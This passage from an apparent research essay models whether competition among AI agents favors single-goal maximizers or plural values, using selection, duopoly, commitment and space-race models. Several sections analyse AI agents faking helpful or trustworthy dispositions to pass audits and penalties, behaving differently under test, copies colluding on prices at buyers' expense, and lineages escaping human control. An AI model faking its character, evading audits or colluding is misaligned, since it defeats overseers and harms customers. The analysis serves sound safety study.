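The first term is the value of that insurance, which is higher when shocks are more common and lower when helping reduces a copy's payoff more. The second accounts for human mistakes, because self-directed copies restored by mistake get the benefit without helping. The third accounts for a lineage's ability to restore itself. If shocks occur in 2% of cycles and helping reduces a copy's payoff by 10%, then 20% of copies are helpful when humans are perfectly accurate and the lineage can't restore itself. The share falls to about 15% if humans are 95% accurate, and to under 4% if the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as humans can.

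Setting $f^*$ to zero gives the minimum accuracy at which selection favors any help at all:

$$s_{\min} = \frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1+h_A/h_H) + p}{(1-p)\,c + 2p}$$

In the example, with no self-restoration, humans must identify helpful copies correctly more than 85.5% of the time. The limit on autonomy, measured by how well a lineage can restore itself relative to human help, is

$$h_{\max} = \frac{(2s-1)\,p}{(1-p)\,c} - (1-s)$$

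This is about 20% with perfect accuracy and about 13% with 95% accuracy. Helpfulness can therefore disappear long before AI systems are as good as humans at restoring themselves.

These figures assume that copies in the same lineage act independently, but copies of one model often won't. If all copies take the same action in each cycle, the lineage can't reduce its risk by having some copies help while others don't, so selection favors either full helpfulness or none. Under Lo and Zhao's formula for this case, selection favors full helpfulness in the example only if humans are at least 99.4% accurate. Even if humans are never wrong, it favors none once the lineage can restore itself more than 0.6% as well as humans can.

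### How the advantage can erode

Helpfulness may disappear even if selection favors it at first, because AI lineages and people both change. A lineage could invest in its own backups. In the example with 95% accuracy, each unit of earnings spent on helping returns nine units of restoration, if a restored copy gains one offspring. Once a unit spent on backups returns more than nine, the fastest-growing lineage spends nothing on helping.

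A growing AI population can have the same effect without new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy can expect less human help as the population grows, so its own ability to recover matters more. When AI can keep growing without human help, helpfulness eventually vanishes. This applies to scarce help such as spare computing power. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao assume help that doesn't run out, such as a software patch that repairs every copy at once.

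People may also leave it to others to judge which systems deserve help, since judging takes effort and everyone shares the benefits of helpful AI. As fewer people judge, accuracy falls, selection favors helpful copies less, and those who still judge get less in return. In the model, careful judging survives only if it brings the judge some private benefit and enough people are already doing it.

Direct control can replace these incentives for a time. Suppose that, as a penalty, humans cut the offspring of copies they judge to be self-directed, and 10% of their judgments are wrong. Helping reduces a copy's offspring by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Genuinely helpful copies then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-directed copies grow fastest if it is weaker, and fakers do if it is stronger, because the mistaken penalties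 then hurt the helpful copies too much. Harris's theorem also predicts deceptive winners, but his model leaves out the offspring lost by faking. In this example, the winner depends on that loss and on how often humans misjudge copies.

The effects of control can fade quickly once it ends. If helping reduces a copy's reproduction by 5% per generation and humans restore helpful and self-directed copies alike, the ratio of helpful to self-directed copies falls by about 92% in 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations now fit into one human generation.

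To see how demanding their conditions are, they drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, assuming no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times. Selection favored some helpfulness in 7.9% of them, and in 2.4% it favored enough to keep the human population from eventually shrinking as AI became more abundant. Adding a reward of 20% of normal earnings raised the 2.4% to 36%. These percentages are not probabilities, because the ranges are illustrative and nobody has good data on how often shocks wipe out whole lineages. Still, they suggest that insurance alone is a weak basis for expecting helpful AI.

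### Plural values or only plural behavior

Selection in these models acts only on what copies do, so it can't distinguish plural values from a single value that produces the same behavior. The 90-to-10 lineage looks like a pluralistic agent because it pursues two things, but it may have only one value. Brennan and colleagues make this point about their own learner. An agent would behave exactly as the learner does if it scored the task $\log(\alpha+k)$ and the rule $\log(\beta+n-k)$, and chose each with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

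A coherent maximizer whose goal was the long-run growth of its lineage would also send 90% of its copies to the task. It could do this without randomizing, by having copies whose serial numbers end in zero keep the rule while the rest pursue the task.

A maximizer that cared only about its own success would behave differently. By the Independence axiom, an agent that prefers the task to the rule can't prefer a coin flip between them to doing the task. Every copy would therefore pursue the task, and the lineage would die out in the first rule-keeping period. So shared shocks can eliminate maximizers that care only about their own success while favoring those whose goals take account of their other copies.

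Animals, too, can behave inconsistently without having inconsistent values. The biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed in 2014 that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can have circular preferences, because the options in front of it carry information about what food it will find next.

For example, suppose a bird can eat a large fruit (10 units of energy, 6 minutes to eat), a medium one (6 units, 3 minutes) or a small one (3 units, 1 minute). It can't look for other food while it eats. In most places the bird can find 1 unit a minute elsewhere, so the large fruit is worth $10-6=4$, the medium one $6-3=3$ and the small one $3-1=2$. It therefore picks large over medium and medium over small. But large and small fruits appear together only in rich places, where it can find 2 units a minute. There the small fruit is worth $3-2=1$ and the large one $10-12=-2$,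 so it picks small over large.

The bird pursues one consistent goal perfectly, but its choices form a cycle, so someone who saw only the fruits would conclude that a money pump could exploit it. A trader could exploit it only by putting large and small fruits together in a poor place, so that the bird misjudged its surroundings. Selection would favor the bird unless such traders were common, but its inconsistency is only apparent and doesn't come from a conflict among its values.

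Plural values might win because they take less computation. The learner needs only two counts for each situation, while an agent that deliberately maximized its lineage's growth would have to estimate how many copies it has, how often they face the same judgment and how much harm each failure does. Heylighen makes a similar argument about animals with separate drives. But neither November paper accounts for the computation each method needs, so neither shows that the simpler method would outcompete the more elaborate one.

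Agents that behave alike in familiar situations can also behave differently in new ones. Brennan and colleagues tested their networks in situations where humans never reward the task. When the stakes were within the training range, the networks trained to predict human rewards and those trained by reinforcement learning both mostly followed the rule. When the task was twice as valuable as anything in training, the standard prediction networks broke the rule 8 to 9% of the time, and the reinforcement learning networks 69 to 83% of the time. Customers whose tasks never exceeded the stakes in training would have little reason to replace either kind.

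## Models in which rivals and partners respond to an agent's character

An agent's success can depend on what others expect it to do as well as on what it does. A rival that knows an agent will match every price cut may never start a price war, and a customer who knows an agent won't lie may give it work that other agents wouldn't get. Lo and Zhao's helpful copies gained similarly when humans restored or paid them.

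Economists study such effects with the indirect evolutionary approach, which *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) traces to papers from the 1970s. In these models, each agent chooses whatever best satisfies its own preferences, which may include fairness, spite or a desire for large sales. But only its material payoff, such as money or offspring, determines how fast its preferences spread. If Friedman's argument about firms were right in general, the surviving agents would be those whose preferences match the material payoff.

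### A duopoly in which the profit maximizer earns less

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. If they produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $1-q_1-q_2$, so firm 1's profit is

$$\pi_1 = (1-q_1-q_2)\,q_1$$

A profit-maximizing firm that expects its rival to produce $q_2$ produces $(1-q_2)/2$. Two such firms each produce 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9.

Now suppose that firm 1 hands its sales to an agent that values each unit sold at an extra 1/4, and that firm 2 knows this. The agent maximizes $(1-q_1-q_2+\tfrac14)\,q_1$, so it produces $(\tfrac54-q_2)/2$. Firm 2 still produces $(1-q_1)/2$. Both conditions hold only when firm 1 produces 1/2 and firm 2 produces 1/4. The price is then 1/4, firm 1 earns 1/8 and firm 2 earns 1/16. Firm 1 earns more than its profit-maximizing rival, and more than it would have earned by maximizing profit itself.

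Firm 1 earns the extra profit because firm 2 produces less. If firm 2 didn't know about the agent and kept producing 1/3, firm 1 would earn less than 1/9. The table also covers a firm that only pretends to have the bias and a firm with a known limit on its output.

| Firm 1 | Its output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
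| Values each unit at an extra 1/4, and firm 2 knows | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Values each unit at an extra 1/4, and firm 2 doesn't know | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.095 | 0.069 |
| Pretends to value each unit at an extra 1/4, and firm 2 believes it | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| Never produces more than 1/4, and firm 2 knows | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

If the biased agent does well, other firms will copy it. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel work out where this ends in a large population whose members meet at random in pairs. They let the two products be imperfect substitutes, with a number $b$ between −1 and 1 for how strongly one firm's output lowers the other's price. With the price scaled as in the example, every firm's bias converges to

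$$\hat\tau = \frac{b^2}{4+2b-b^2}$$

When products are identical, $b$ is 1, the limit of the range covered. Solving the example directly gives a bias of 1/5, the same as the formula. When every firm has this bias, each earns 0.08. A lone profit maximizer among them would earn 0.071, so profit maximizers can't spread again. Competition has lowered every firm's profit and cut the price customers pay from 0.33 to 0.20.

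The extra 1/4 can also come from a mistake. An agent that wrongly believes buyers will pay 1/4 more than they will behaves the same way, so in this market optimists replace firms with accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley's complete markets gave the opposite result because a trader's false beliefs only led to bad bets, whereas here the false belief deters a rival.

Which bias wins depends on the game and on which biases are available. Heifetz and colleagues find that when firms can differ only in how much they care about each other's profits, firms selling substitutes become spiteful and firms selling complements become altruistic. For substitutes with $b = 0.2$, each firm ends up willing to pay $1 to cost its rival $11. For complements with $b = -0.2$, such as printers and ink, each ends up willing to pay $1 to earn its partner $9.

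### Why some bias nearly always pays

The duopoly isn't a special case. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's real payoff, some degree of the distortion benefits the player. Let $\tau$ be the degree of the bias, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the actions that the players end up choosing. A small bias changes player 1's real payoff at the rate

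$$\frac{d\pi_1}{d\tau} = \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial y_1}\frac{dy_1}{d\tau} + \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial y_2}\frac{dy_2}{d\tau}$$

The first term is the player's loss from acting on the wrong goal. It is zero when the bias is zero, because an unbiased player already chooses the action with the highest payoff, and a tiny deviation from that action barely lowers the payoff. The second term is the effect of the rival's response, and it is almost never zero. In the duopoly, a bias of 0.01 makes firm 1 overproduce, which lowers its payoff by about 0.00004, but firm 2's resulting cut in output raises firm 1's payoff by about 0.0011.

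So if agents with higher payoffs spread faster, a population won't settle on agents that simply maximize their payoffs. Heifetz and colleagues note that "spreading" can mean taking part in a larger share of interactions, which fits firms that give more work to their most successful agent.

The theorem assumes that players can see each other's preferences and can adjust their actions by small amounts. If players can only sign a contract or refuse it, a slight bias may change nobody's decision. The helpful bias can be altruistic or spiteful, depending on the game, and where a little of one helps, a little of the other usually hurts.

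The example refutes the claim that selection favors agents that directly maximize their own success, but not the claim that it favors consistent agents. The sales agent ranks every outcome on one scale, profit plus a quarter for each unit sold, so it coherently maximizes something other than profit. It also produces 50% more than a profit maximizer would, so it isn't a milder agent.

An agent that follows a rule can do as well as the biased agent. If firm 2 knows that firm 1 will produce 1/2 no matter what, outputs and profits are the same. But only some rules help. A firm known never to produce more than 1/4 earns 0.094, because its rival produces more in response.

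Defenders of the original argument could say that the owner is now the maximizer instead of the agent. If the rival has no bias, firm 1's profit is $(1+2\tau)(1-\tau)/9$, so a profit-maximizing owner would give its sales agent a bias of $\tau = 1/4$. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their result implies that in almost every strategic interaction, a player can gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from its own. This leaves open whether competition favors owners who maximize profit, but such owners would have a reason to deploy AI agents that don't.

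### When others can't see the bias

Heifetz and colleagues also let players see each other's preferences in only some of their encounters. If firms see the bias in a fraction $v$ of encounters, the duopoly settles on a bias of

$$\hat\tau = \frac{2v}{9+v}$$

The bias is 0.2 when firms always see it, 0.105 when they see it half the time, and 0.022 when they see it a tenth of the time. The bias disappears only if firms never see it. So partial visibility keeps profit maximizers from taking over, but the agents that do take over may be very close to profit maximizers.

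In a 2007 paper on games with a finite number of actions, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that when players always see each other's preferences, a stable population must reach an efficient outcome, meaning that its members do as well as they could by all behaving alike. When players never see each other's preferences and meet at random, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which nobody could earn more by changing only their own action.

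The prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters whether agents can see one another's dispositions. Suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its victim earns 0. In a population of defectors, everyone earns 1. A few newcomers that cooperate with agents they recognize as sharing their disposition, and defect against everyone else, would earn 1 from the defectors and 3 from one another, so they would spread. If dispositions are hidden, the newcomers can't tell whom to cooperate with, and cooperating with everyone would earn them 0 from each defector.

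Rivals may not need to see a preference directly, because they can learn from experience. Suppose firm 2 knows nothing about firm 1's agent and responds each month to the previous month's output. Firm 1 earns 0.095 in the first month, less than a profit maximizer would earn, but 0.124 in the second. Heifetz and colleagues therefore think their results hold approximately if agents learn about one another faster than selection changes the population. A company that replaced its sales agent every month would keep earning the lower first-month profit.

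### Agents that tend to meet their own kind

Selection doesn't always favor self-interested agents when preferences are hidden. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, assume that agents can't see each other's preferences but are more likely to meet others who share them, as happens among relatives and neighbors. Their index of assortativity, $\sigma$, is roughly the share of a rare type's encounters that are with its own type. It is 0 if everyone meets at random and 1 if each type meets only itself.

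They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, selection favors agents with the utility function

$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is the material payoff from doing $x$ when the other does $y$. The first term is self-interest. The second is the payoff the agent would get if the other did the same as it does, a version of Kant's test of whether one could will one's rule to be a universal law. The weight $\kappa$ is the degree of morality, and the stable weight equals $\sigma$. Purely self-interested agents lose out whenever $\sigma$ is above zero and one agent's payoff depends on what the other does.

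In the duopoly, two firms with this utility function each produce $1/(3+\kappa)$. Suppose a quarter of a rare type's encounters are with its own type, so that $\kappa$ settles at 1/4. Each firm then produces 0.308 and earns 0.1183, more than either would earn if both maximized profit. A rare profit maximizer in this population produces 0.342. It earns 0.1198 against one of the other firms, slightly more than they earn against each other, but only 0.1081 against another profit maximizer. Its average is 0.1169, below 0.1183, so profit maximizers decline.

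Alger and Weibull name common ancestry as a source of assortativity, and copies of an AI model share an ancestor. But a model's popularity isn't enough to produce assortativity. If 60% of the agents in a market run the same model and agents meet at random, 60% of everyone's encounters are with that model, whichever model they run themselves, so the index of assortativity $\sigma$ is zero. Assortativity arises if, for example, a new model makes up 1% of all agents but has a quarter of its dealings with its own copies because one company uses it in both purchasing and the warehouse.

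"Moral" here means considerate toward the other player, and buyers aren't players in this game. As $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1, the price rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the monopoly price. If copies of one AI model set prices for competing sellers, this kind of morality would amount to collusion. Hendrycks worried that AI systems would cooperate among themselves at people's expense, and this game shows one way that could happen without any copy recognizing another.

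Partly moral agents also violate Independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Suppose two copies of an agent must each pick one of two jobs without communicating, and each earns 1 if they pick different jobs and nothing if they pick the same one. A fully moral copy judges each strategy by what it would earn if both copies used it. Always picking the first job would earn nothing, and so would always picking the second, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2 on average. The copy therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to either job, which violates Independence. Alger and Weibull point out that such an agent isn't irrational, since it still maximizes a well-defined function of both players' strategies. Selection has favored an agent that has one consistent objective but isn't the textbook expected utility maximizer over its own actions.

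### Commitment and trust

The biased sales agent has an advantage because firm 2 is certain that the agent will overproduce. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Thomas Schelling recalls that he thought of this idea as commitment. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." For example, an enemy may give up if it sees that an army has burned the bridges behind it and so has fewer options.

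Commitment can win partners as well as deter rivals. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, uses the example of a person who blushes when lying. The blush is embarrassing at the time, but being known to blush helps where people need to trust one another. Frank models opportunities that people can take only by committing to do something that will later seem unattractive.

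Suppose a company pays $10 for an AI agent to negotiate with a supplier, and tells the agent the highest price it will accept. The supplier would secretly pay the agent's operator $15 for that figure. The company gains $20 if the agent keeps the secret and loses $40 if it doesn't. An agent that maximizes its operator's income would sell the figure, so a company that understands this won't hire it, and the operator earns nothing. An agent with a rule against disclosing secrets gets the job and earns its operator $10. Hendrycks pointed out that a constraint removes options, but here the agent without the rule loses the job because it has the extra option.

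The maximizer can't solve the problem by promising to keep quiet, because once it has the job it would do better to break the promise. It needs a disposition to keep quiet that lasts after it is hired, and the company has to be able to see that disposition.

So constrained agents can win more delegated work, but only some constraints help them win it. A company wants an agent that won't betray it, but may be happy for that agent to bluff a supplier. A supplier with other customers can push back by offering better terms to buyers whose agents tell the truth. Trust therefore favors constraints that protect those who can take their business elsewhere, and does little for anyone else.

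If agents can choose their partners, honest ones may also seek each other out. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* argues that models of preference evolution are incomplete without partner choice, because preferences affect who deals with whom, and the resulting matches affect which preferences spread. Partner choice could create the assortativity that Alger and Weibull take as given. But honest agents will find it harder to choose each other if they can't tell what potential partners are like.

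### Whether anyone can see an AI agent's dispositions

AI agents could be easier to assess than people. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a rival or customer can run its own copy through thousands of simulated negotiations before the real one, which no employer can do with a job applicant. This comes close to the case of visible preferences, but the weights don't reveal any instructions or further training a company has added. A model that keeps secrets in testing may sell them when its operator tells it to. Having the weights also doesn't make a model's behavior easy to understand, so a tester learns only about the situations it thinks to try.

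Commitment is difficult in general when an agent's instructions are easy to change. In the duopoly, firm 1 gains from telling firm 2 that its agent is biased and then secretly instructing the agent to maximize profit. A human sales manager's passion for market share is harder to change. To commit through an AI agent, a company would have to show that it can't change the agent before the deal is done, perhaps by letting an outside party run it.

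An audit could cover an agent's instructions as well as its model, but it describes only the version tested. It can also miss the rare failures that Müller and colleagues warned about. Audits are therefore better at showing how an agent behaves in everyday dealings than how it behaves in the one deal where it would gain most from betrayal.

Two companies that use the same model can each learn something about the other's agent by watching their own. That may help them cooperate, but it can also help each exploit the other's habits, and it can support the collusion in the duopoly.

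Partners can judge an agent by its track record without access to the agent itself. Thousands of copies can build a shared reputation quickly, and a single betrayal damages it for all of them, which gives the developer a strong reason to prevent betrayals. But a track record only covers the stakes the agent has faced. An operator that turns down $15 bribes to protect its reputation might still take one of $15,000.

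### What faking does to the advantage

A firm that could fake a disposition would do better than one that had it. If firm 1 convinces firm 2 that its agent values each unit at an extra 1/4, firm 2 produces 1/4. Firm 1's most profitable response is then to produce 3/8, which earns it 0.141 instead of 0.125. But if faking is free, every firm will claim to have the disposition, rivals will stop believing the claims, and each firm will earn 1/9 again.

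A genuine disposition can survive even when it is possible to fake it. In the duopoly the faker earns 1/64 more than the truly biased firm, so a cost of more than a ninth of the faker's profit would outweigh the gain. Frank argues that involuntary reactions such as blushing put fakers at a similar disadvantage, since a person with enough control to suppress them might also react more slowly to danger. Heifetz and colleagues model faking with a payoff loss that grows with the square of the gap between the signal and the true disposition. The population still doesn't converge on payoff maximizers, as long as the players' actions affect one another.

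The computing power needed to behave differently under test, or the risk of exposure, might deter AI agents from faking their character, but neither is reliably large. How strong the deterrent must be depends on how much a successful faker can gain, which is much more in the negotiating example than in the duopoly.

Suppose the company hires only agents that pass an audit, and 95% of trustworthy agents pass. A trustworthy agent earns an average of $9.50 per application. An untrustworthy agent that passes earns $25, the fee plus the bribe. Trustworthy agents therefore spread only if the audit catches more than 62% of untrustworthy ones. If the bribe were $150, the audit would have to catch about 94%.

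A weaker audit can cause the market to collapse. If untrustworthy agents pass half the time, they earn $12.50 per application and multiply. The company breaks even when two thirds of the agents it hires are trustworthy. Once trustworthy agents make up less than about 51% of applicants, fewer than two thirds of those that pass the audit are trustworthy, so the company stops hiring any agents for this work, even trustworthy ones.

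## Whether agents with plural values can copy a maximizer's strategy

Agents with mild or plural values might survive competition by competing as hard as any maximizer until the contest ends, then using the resources they won to pursue what they value. An untrustworthy agent can use a similar strategy to pass an audit, behaving like a trustworthy one until it has the job.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes its name from an argument about symmetrical games such as tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if moving second, and also win. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano's assumption about AI is that an agent can turn any good plan for having a long-term impact into a plan for acquiring flexible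 influence, such as money or computing power, which it can later use for anything.

Suppose one AI-run firm wants to fill warehouses with paperclips and another wants to pay for hospitals. Both first need money, computing power and legal protection, so they could run their businesses identically for decades. They would then grow equally fast, so the covariance between fitness and values in the Price equation would be zero, and the hospital firm would keep its initial share of the economy. Competition would select for how firms behave without selecting for their values. But in the meantime, the hospital firm would be as ruthless as its rival to the people it dealt with.

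### What early spending costs

Suppose two agents start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a period. The other spends a fifth of its gains on things it values, so it grows by 8%. After $t$ periods the second agent's share of their combined wealth is

$$\frac{1.08^t}{1.08^t+1.10^t}$$

which is about 14% after 100 periods. The table compares this agent with two that spend early and then stop. Each competes against an agent that always reinvests everything.

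| What the agent spends | Share after 10 periods | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of its gains in every period | 45% | 29% | 14% | 2% |
| A fifth of its gains for ten periods, then nothing | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 40% of its starting wealth at once, then nothing | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

Only continued spending drives an agent's share toward zero. Christiano makes a similar point about people who care partly about the present. As a first approximation, he counts only their preferences about the long term, so someone who cares less than others about the long term starts with a smaller share, but that share doesn't keep shrinking. A commenter replied that even a single loss could be serious if people would wish on reflection that they had given the long term more weight.

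The spender would also do better by its own standards if it waited, provided it doesn't mind when it spends. After 100 periods, the agent that spends a fifth of its gains has spent about 550 times its starting wealth and has about 2,200 times its starting wealth left. If it had reinvested everything, it would have about 13,800 times its starting wealth to spend. An agent that discounts the future by more than 10% a period would still rather spend now, so patience matters here as it did in the market models.

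Deferral also has to end at some point. If the patient agent starts spending a fifth of its gains after period 100 while its rival keeps reinvesting, the patient agent's share falls from 50% to 14% by period 200. So waiting protects an agent's values only if growth eventually stops mattering, perhaps because nobody can take what the agent already holds. Otherwise it must either lose share or never spend, and if it never spends, it is hard to distinguish from an agent that only wants to grow.

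### Races to colonize space

The longest races that anyone has modeled are races to settle other stars. They are speculative, but they show what determines the cost of carrying values along. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonies that each launch many probes, which he calls seeds, toward unclaimed stars. Whoever arrives first owns the star. Colonists vary enough in their values, and act independently enough, for selection to work on them. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are those whose strategy solves

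$$\max\ \frac{x}{T} \quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{R}{C\,A} \ge 1$$

Here $x$ is the distance a seed travels, $T$ is the time from one landing to the next, $R$ is the resources the colony has gathered when it launches, and $C$ is the resources each seed requires. $A$ is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the trip. The fraction is therefore the number of surviving seeds per colony, and it equals one at the frontier. If two survived on average, some lineage could launch sooner with fewer seeds and pull ahead.

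This leaves nothing for other purposes. A frontier colony that set aside 1% of its resources for music would have 0.99 surviving seeds instead of one, and after 100 generations its lineage would have shrunk to 37% of its original size. It could wait until it had gathered enough for both, but then it would fall behind the frontier.

Selection in Hanson's model produces colonists who are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the moving frontier, but who discount returns that arrive behind it. Most of the settled volume would eventually lie far behind the frontier, and even there he expects the few remaining colonists to hurry to catch up, leaving large amounts of resources unused.

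One reply is that colonists with other values could travel at almost full speed and enjoy the stars later. A probe that can build a colony must already carry a huge amount of information. Instructions to create something worthwhile after the race might add a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth, so over 10 billion light years it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind. The lag is also limited, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond roughly 15 billion light years out of reach. Colonists could compare copies of their software and correct errors, so the instructions needn't mutate as genes do. Once few unclaimed stars remained, these colonists would have no reason to burn the rest for speed.

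Whether a tiny lag matters depends on how the winnings are divided. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers two groups from the same species who can see each other's plans. The group with more resources sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations slightly faster, and gets everything. There, an agent with 49% of the wealth would get nothing, just like the agent whose early spending left it with 14%.

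A hundredth of a light year is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. If nothing in the race were random, a group that arrived four days late everywhere would also lose everything. But if each probe's arrival time varied independently with a standard deviation of a year, the slower group would arrive first at 49.7% of the most distant destinations. Sandberg's result also weakens if groups can hide their plans, because the poorer one can then send faster probes to a few targets. And once both groups reach the highest speed their probes can survive, extra resources no longer give an advantage.

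A market where the best product wins nearly every customer is like Sandberg's race, in which a small handicap can eliminate a competitor at once. When firms reinvest for many rounds, the market is closer to Hanson's model, and a small handicap eliminates a competitor only if it keeps compounding.

### Values that an agent can't postpone

An agent gives up little by copying a rival only if its values concern what happens after the contest. Joe Carlsmith, whose talk described the locust-like value system mentioned earlier, lists several cases in which an agent with good values might be unable to copy a rival. The clearest case is an agent with side constraints. An agent that values hospitals can build them later, but one that refuses to lie can't lie now and make up for it afterward, because its rule restricts how it gathers resources.

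A similar problem arises if the most competitive strategy directly causes something the agent wants to prevent, such as suffering or tyranny. Carlsmith notes that liberal societies have done well for about a century, a small sample of the possible political arrangements. An agent may also have something to protect that its rivals don't, such as fragile biological humans. Some values may be harder to persuade people of than others. An agent that stops to check whether its plans are acceptable may also lose to rivals that don't.

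The hardest case is an agent with locust-like values, which wants to burn resources as fast as possible. If burning a whole galaxy gets it to the next one 1% faster, it will burn the galaxy, and rivals who would rather use galaxies must do the same or fall behind. A locust would also refuse any agreement to slow down. Two firms in a wasteful race would both gain from such an agreement, even if one of them wanted only paperclips, because each wants resources left over at the end. Carlsmith treats that kind of race as a separate problem, which coordination could solve.

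Carlsmith concedes that he chose the rival. It would be surprising if no possible value system had an advantage over one's own, and a locust matters only if some process produces it. He thinks competition might, because an agent that comes to value resources for their own sake may gain an advantage at each step. But this depends on the locust doing something that a patient competitor won't. If waiting loses almost nothing, as in the reply to Hanson, the two behave alike for most of the race and selection barely favors either.

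### Limits on competition

If some good values would lose an open contest, people could restrict the contest. They could forbid creating locust-like agents, or limit military buildup, population growth or the settlement of space. Carlsmith is unsure whether this is possible. An authority strong enough to do it would need great foresight, and would have to prevent internal conflict and keep its values from drifting while selection continued at many levels below it. Hanson (2008) also thinks the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He points out that in biology, coordination is only local, within a body or a tribe.

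Carlsmith also worries that limits on competition could do harm even if they worked. People who favor central control tend to picture the version they prefer, but they might get a totalitarian one, or a stagnant one that protects incumbents as guilds and monopolies do. He still concludes that the best futures would require substantial limits on competition, at least against locust-like values. He is more optimistic about avoiding wasteful races, since better technology may help rivals make credible commitments. He also suspects that a world of locusts would be less empty than it sounds, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

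One commenter on his talk thinks the danger is smaller. They see about an 80% chance that defense is easier than attack in space, which would let whoever reaches a region first keep it with few resources. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value. The estimate relies on the general point that attacking across such distances is slow and takes a lot of resources, not on a model.

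### Values that help an agent compete

An agent doesn't need to hide its values during the contest if they already help it win. Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego* that human kindness and justice came out of harsh competition, because groups that cooperated beat individuals who fought alone, and those groups needed ways to punish cheats.

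He also cites plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean without one kind taking over. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. The example shows diversity among competitors but not plural values within any of them, since agents that each pursued a different single goal would be just as diverse.

Millidge's argument about cooperation is more relevant to side constraints. In his account, rules such as "thou shalt not steal" summarize game theory that people can't work out each time. An AI with enough computing power could calculate exactly when stealing would benefit it, and would not need the rule. The rules also depend on agents having roughly equal power, meeting repeatedly and remembering past dealings. He doubts that any one AI would easily become stronger than all the others together, so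 the others could still form coalitions against an AI that bullied them. But, like reciprocity in Hendrycks's account, such coalitions would not protect people once people had little to offer.

### Whether successors keep the values

Deferral also assumes that the agent that eventually spends the wealth shares the values of the one that saved it. One objection, made in 2022, is that an AI that improves itself has to design successors, and checking that a new design keeps the old values takes resources and rules out promising designs that the agent can't check. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power can skip the checks. It can also make copies more freely, because it doesn't mind if some of them change. Similarly, some countries have become very influential through colonies that later broke away from them. The objection's author gives at least a 30% chance that competition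 will go on shaping values indefinitely.

But an agent whose successors are unlike it soon has few descendants like itself, so the author expects competition to favor some intermediate degree of stability.

Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth and could both grow by 10% a period. One gives up half a percentage point of growth to check its successors, which keeps its values intact. The other doesn't check, and each period 1% of its members that still hold the original values lose them. After 100 periods, the careful lineage has about 39% of the total wealth, members of the careless lineage that keep their original values have 22%, and members that have drifted have the remaining 39%. After 500 periods, the careful lineage has 9% and the careless lineage's members with their original values have 0.6%, so about 90% of the wealth belongs to members that have drifted.

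This counts against the prediction that competition produces maximizers of a fixed goal. A paperclip maximizer has to check its successors as carefully as the hospital firm does, so both lose to lineages that don't care what their successors want. But the winners may still be relentless, and they can also be consistent, because an agent that values power for a broad range of successors has a utility function, though a permissive one.

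An agent can easily verify an exact copy of itself, as the reply to Hanson assumed, but a redesigned mind is hard to verify. One conjecture in the 2022 argument is that the pressure toward carelessness is greatest where agents are moving into unfamiliar territory, including unfamiliar designs. If AI design eventually stopped improving much, the advantage of carelessness would shrink.

### Whether contextual values allow patience

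The hospital firm has one lasting goal to return to, but an agent with contextual values may not. A commenter on Christiano's essay raises a related problem. An AI that serves a user's short-term wishes has no long-term goal of its own, so it can't simply run the procedure that a rival with such a goal used to find its plan. If it also goes along with the user's mistakes, it will fall behind a rival that doesn't make them. Christiano answers that the user's short-term wishes can include acquiring flexible influence and staying in control of it.

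Saving is difficult for an agent with contextual values because occasions for spending also activate its wish to spend. Suppose the purchasing assistant managed its own growing budget. It is generous when a customer complains, and may feel no pull toward generosity at other times. To save money so that it could treat customers better in ten years, it would have to refuse a voucher to the customer complaining now, for the sake of future customers who aren't activating its generosity.

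An agent that is patient in only most contexts still falls behind a maximizer. If the generous shard controls the budget in one period out of five and spends all of that period's gains, the assistant grows by 10% in 80 periods out of 100 and not at all in the other 20. Against a rival that always reinvests, it ends up with about 13% of their combined wealth, slightly less than the agent that spends a fifth of its gains in every period.

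So patience does require some of the unity that the argument from competition predicts, but only about resources. More money serves the assistant's frugality, caution and generosity alike, so it can reinvest without deciding how much each is worth. It has to divide the money only when it starts spending, and a fixed split would be enough. It needs a consistent policy on saving across all contexts, but not a utility function that ranks everything.

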